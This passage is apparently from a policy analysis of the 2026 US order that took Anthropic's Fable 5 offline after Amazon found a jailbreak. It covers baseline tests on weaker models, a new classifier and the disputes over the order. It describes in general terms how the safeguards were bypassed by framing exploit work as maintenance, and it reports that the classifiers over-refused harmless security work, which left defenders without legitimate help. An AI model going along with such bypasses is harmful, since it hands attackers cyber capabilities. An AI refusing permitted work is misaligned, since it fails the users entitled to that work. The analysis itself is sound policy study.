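David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to his account, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass in a model Anthropic itself had treated as a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

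Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic denies the company refused to resolve the problem. It also reports Anthropic's claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. In Axios' earlier account, a source close to the company made a weaker claim, that the government knew of the plans and did not object. No published document settles either dispute. A signed record of what officials had examined and agreed to would have settled the dispute over approval.

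The officials' caution had some technical basis. Anthropic had spent two months warning that the underlying model was too dangerous for general release, and the safeguards were the only barrier between it and the public. Outsiders had found a gap in them within days. The UK institute was still working on its own jailbreak, which it thought it might extend to complete attacks. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous capabilities were imminent. If the officials were right, waiting could have led to irreversible attacks, whereas Anthropic could restore a suspended product.

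That is a good argument for a short pause to test the finding, but a weaker one for an order that didn't specify which test result would end it. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

Officials also had worries that no red-team report on Fable 5 could have addressed. Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House did not raise Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the company's earlier clashes with the government had influenced the order. How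 much the jailbreak mattered compared with this distrust can only be inferred.

### Could weaker models do the same?

During the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether the Amazon technique had given anyone a new capability. It found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

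Nearly all of these technical details come from Anthropic or from an expert it had approached. Amazon told reporters that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. Dozens of security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that models like Mythos are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". Moussouris notes that the signatories hadn't read the paper, so their experience is relevant to what AI models can do in general but isn't evidence about Amazon's results.

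The comparison is quite convincing evidence that this exploit alone was no reason to withdraw Fable 5, since a small, older model can write it too. But a task that every model can do cannot show how they differ. Officials feared that the technique, or a variant of it, would unlock the abilities that made Mythos special, and testing that required trying the technique on harder tasks.

The system card includes a suitable test, in which models write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Testers could have run the same test on Fable 5 with the Amazon technique. A score near 8.8% would have meant that the technique added almost nothing to what the public already had, while a score near 88% would have justified the government's alarm.

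Anthropic states that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post gives no result from a test like this. The conclusion is still plausible, because Fable 5's classifiers had flagged 407 of 410 runs in another exploit-writing test without a jailbreak attempt, and disguising an attack that long as maintenance should be harder than disguising a request to repair one file.

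### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" in the report, and Anthropic's post gives no figure for variants.

The new classifier may also have made little difference to attackers, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's comparison tests had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities. If those tests were wrong and the technique did give attackers capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, the classifier mattered more, but then Anthropic's first response was too relaxed.

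The change inconvenienced legitimate users. Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it describes the behaviour Amazon unlocked as falling in this borderline area. Security researchers were already complaining at launch. One at IBM said the model refused even to read a blog post if the subject was remotely related to hacking, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. The new classifier flags still more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can weigh the benefit of the change against the inconvenience.

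Moussouris had predicted this trade-off. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it, so her first claim looks too strong, but the extra false alarms support the second. After the model returned, she published a follow-up titled "We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

Anthropic reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order that forced the model offline. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards the model had at the time. But Anthropic is summarizing the testers' opinion and gives no scores or description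 of the tests, so its account should carry less weight than a report from CAISI itself.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. It's unclear how much that evaluation depended on the new classifier and how much on Anthropic's other promises, such as earlier government access to future models.

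Since then Anthropic has loosened some of its safeguards. In August it cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the new model will allow some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 blocked. Less than a year after the order, Anthropic was deliberately permitting some work of the general kind that had prompted it. FAR.AI's July tests found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which is some outside support for its safeguards, but the tests used only fixed attacks in chat.

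### What was missing on 12 June

Anthropic acknowledges that there was no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Under the draft scale it later published, both sides would have answered the same questions, but probably differently, because they disagreed about what attackers had gained.

A baseline comparison would have helped more. Amazon's researchers had a partial one because they had included an Opus model in their tests. Anthropic was already arguing on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, but it didn't publish the detailed results until 18 days later. Running a handful of prompts through eight models shouldn't take more than a day or two, though doing it properly in 90 minutes would be hard. If Amazon's report had included results from other companies' models, Bessent could have asked on the first day whether the finding was specific to Fable 5.

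Anthropic had partly stated which jailbreaks it would tolerate. It had warned that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and it released Fable 5 knowing about several narrow jailbreaks. It promised to update its defences quickly if somebody made a universal jailbreak public. It had not said what would make it suspend the model, or what it would do about a narrow jailbreak that a major customer considered dangerous. Anthropic and the government therefore argued about whether the company was taking the problem seriously. A written rule, such as suspending access if a jailbreak let the model complete any Firefox exploit that Opus 4.8 could not, would have let them argue about a test result instead.

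The legal authority for the department's order was also unsettled. The executive order signed ten days earlier provided only for voluntary pre-release testing. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 power over emerging technologies that, according to an export-control expert cited by Dawn, it had never used. Other experts doubted that the rules cover a model that people use remotely, because the company doesn't send it anywhere. The department's order was also poorly suited to the problem, because it restricted access by nationality, while a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. It stopped American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from anyone else.

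Supplying all four might not have kept Fable 5 online, given how little some officials trusted the company, but it would have made the officials' reasons easier to see. If the government had suspended the model despite a clean baseline comparison and a rule that the jailbreak didn't violate, the public could have concluded that the decision had some other cause.

In the letter lifting the controls, which Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman quote in their Reuters report, Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right" to reimpose a licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The quoted passage doesn't define how serious a jailbreak would have to be to count as such a change.
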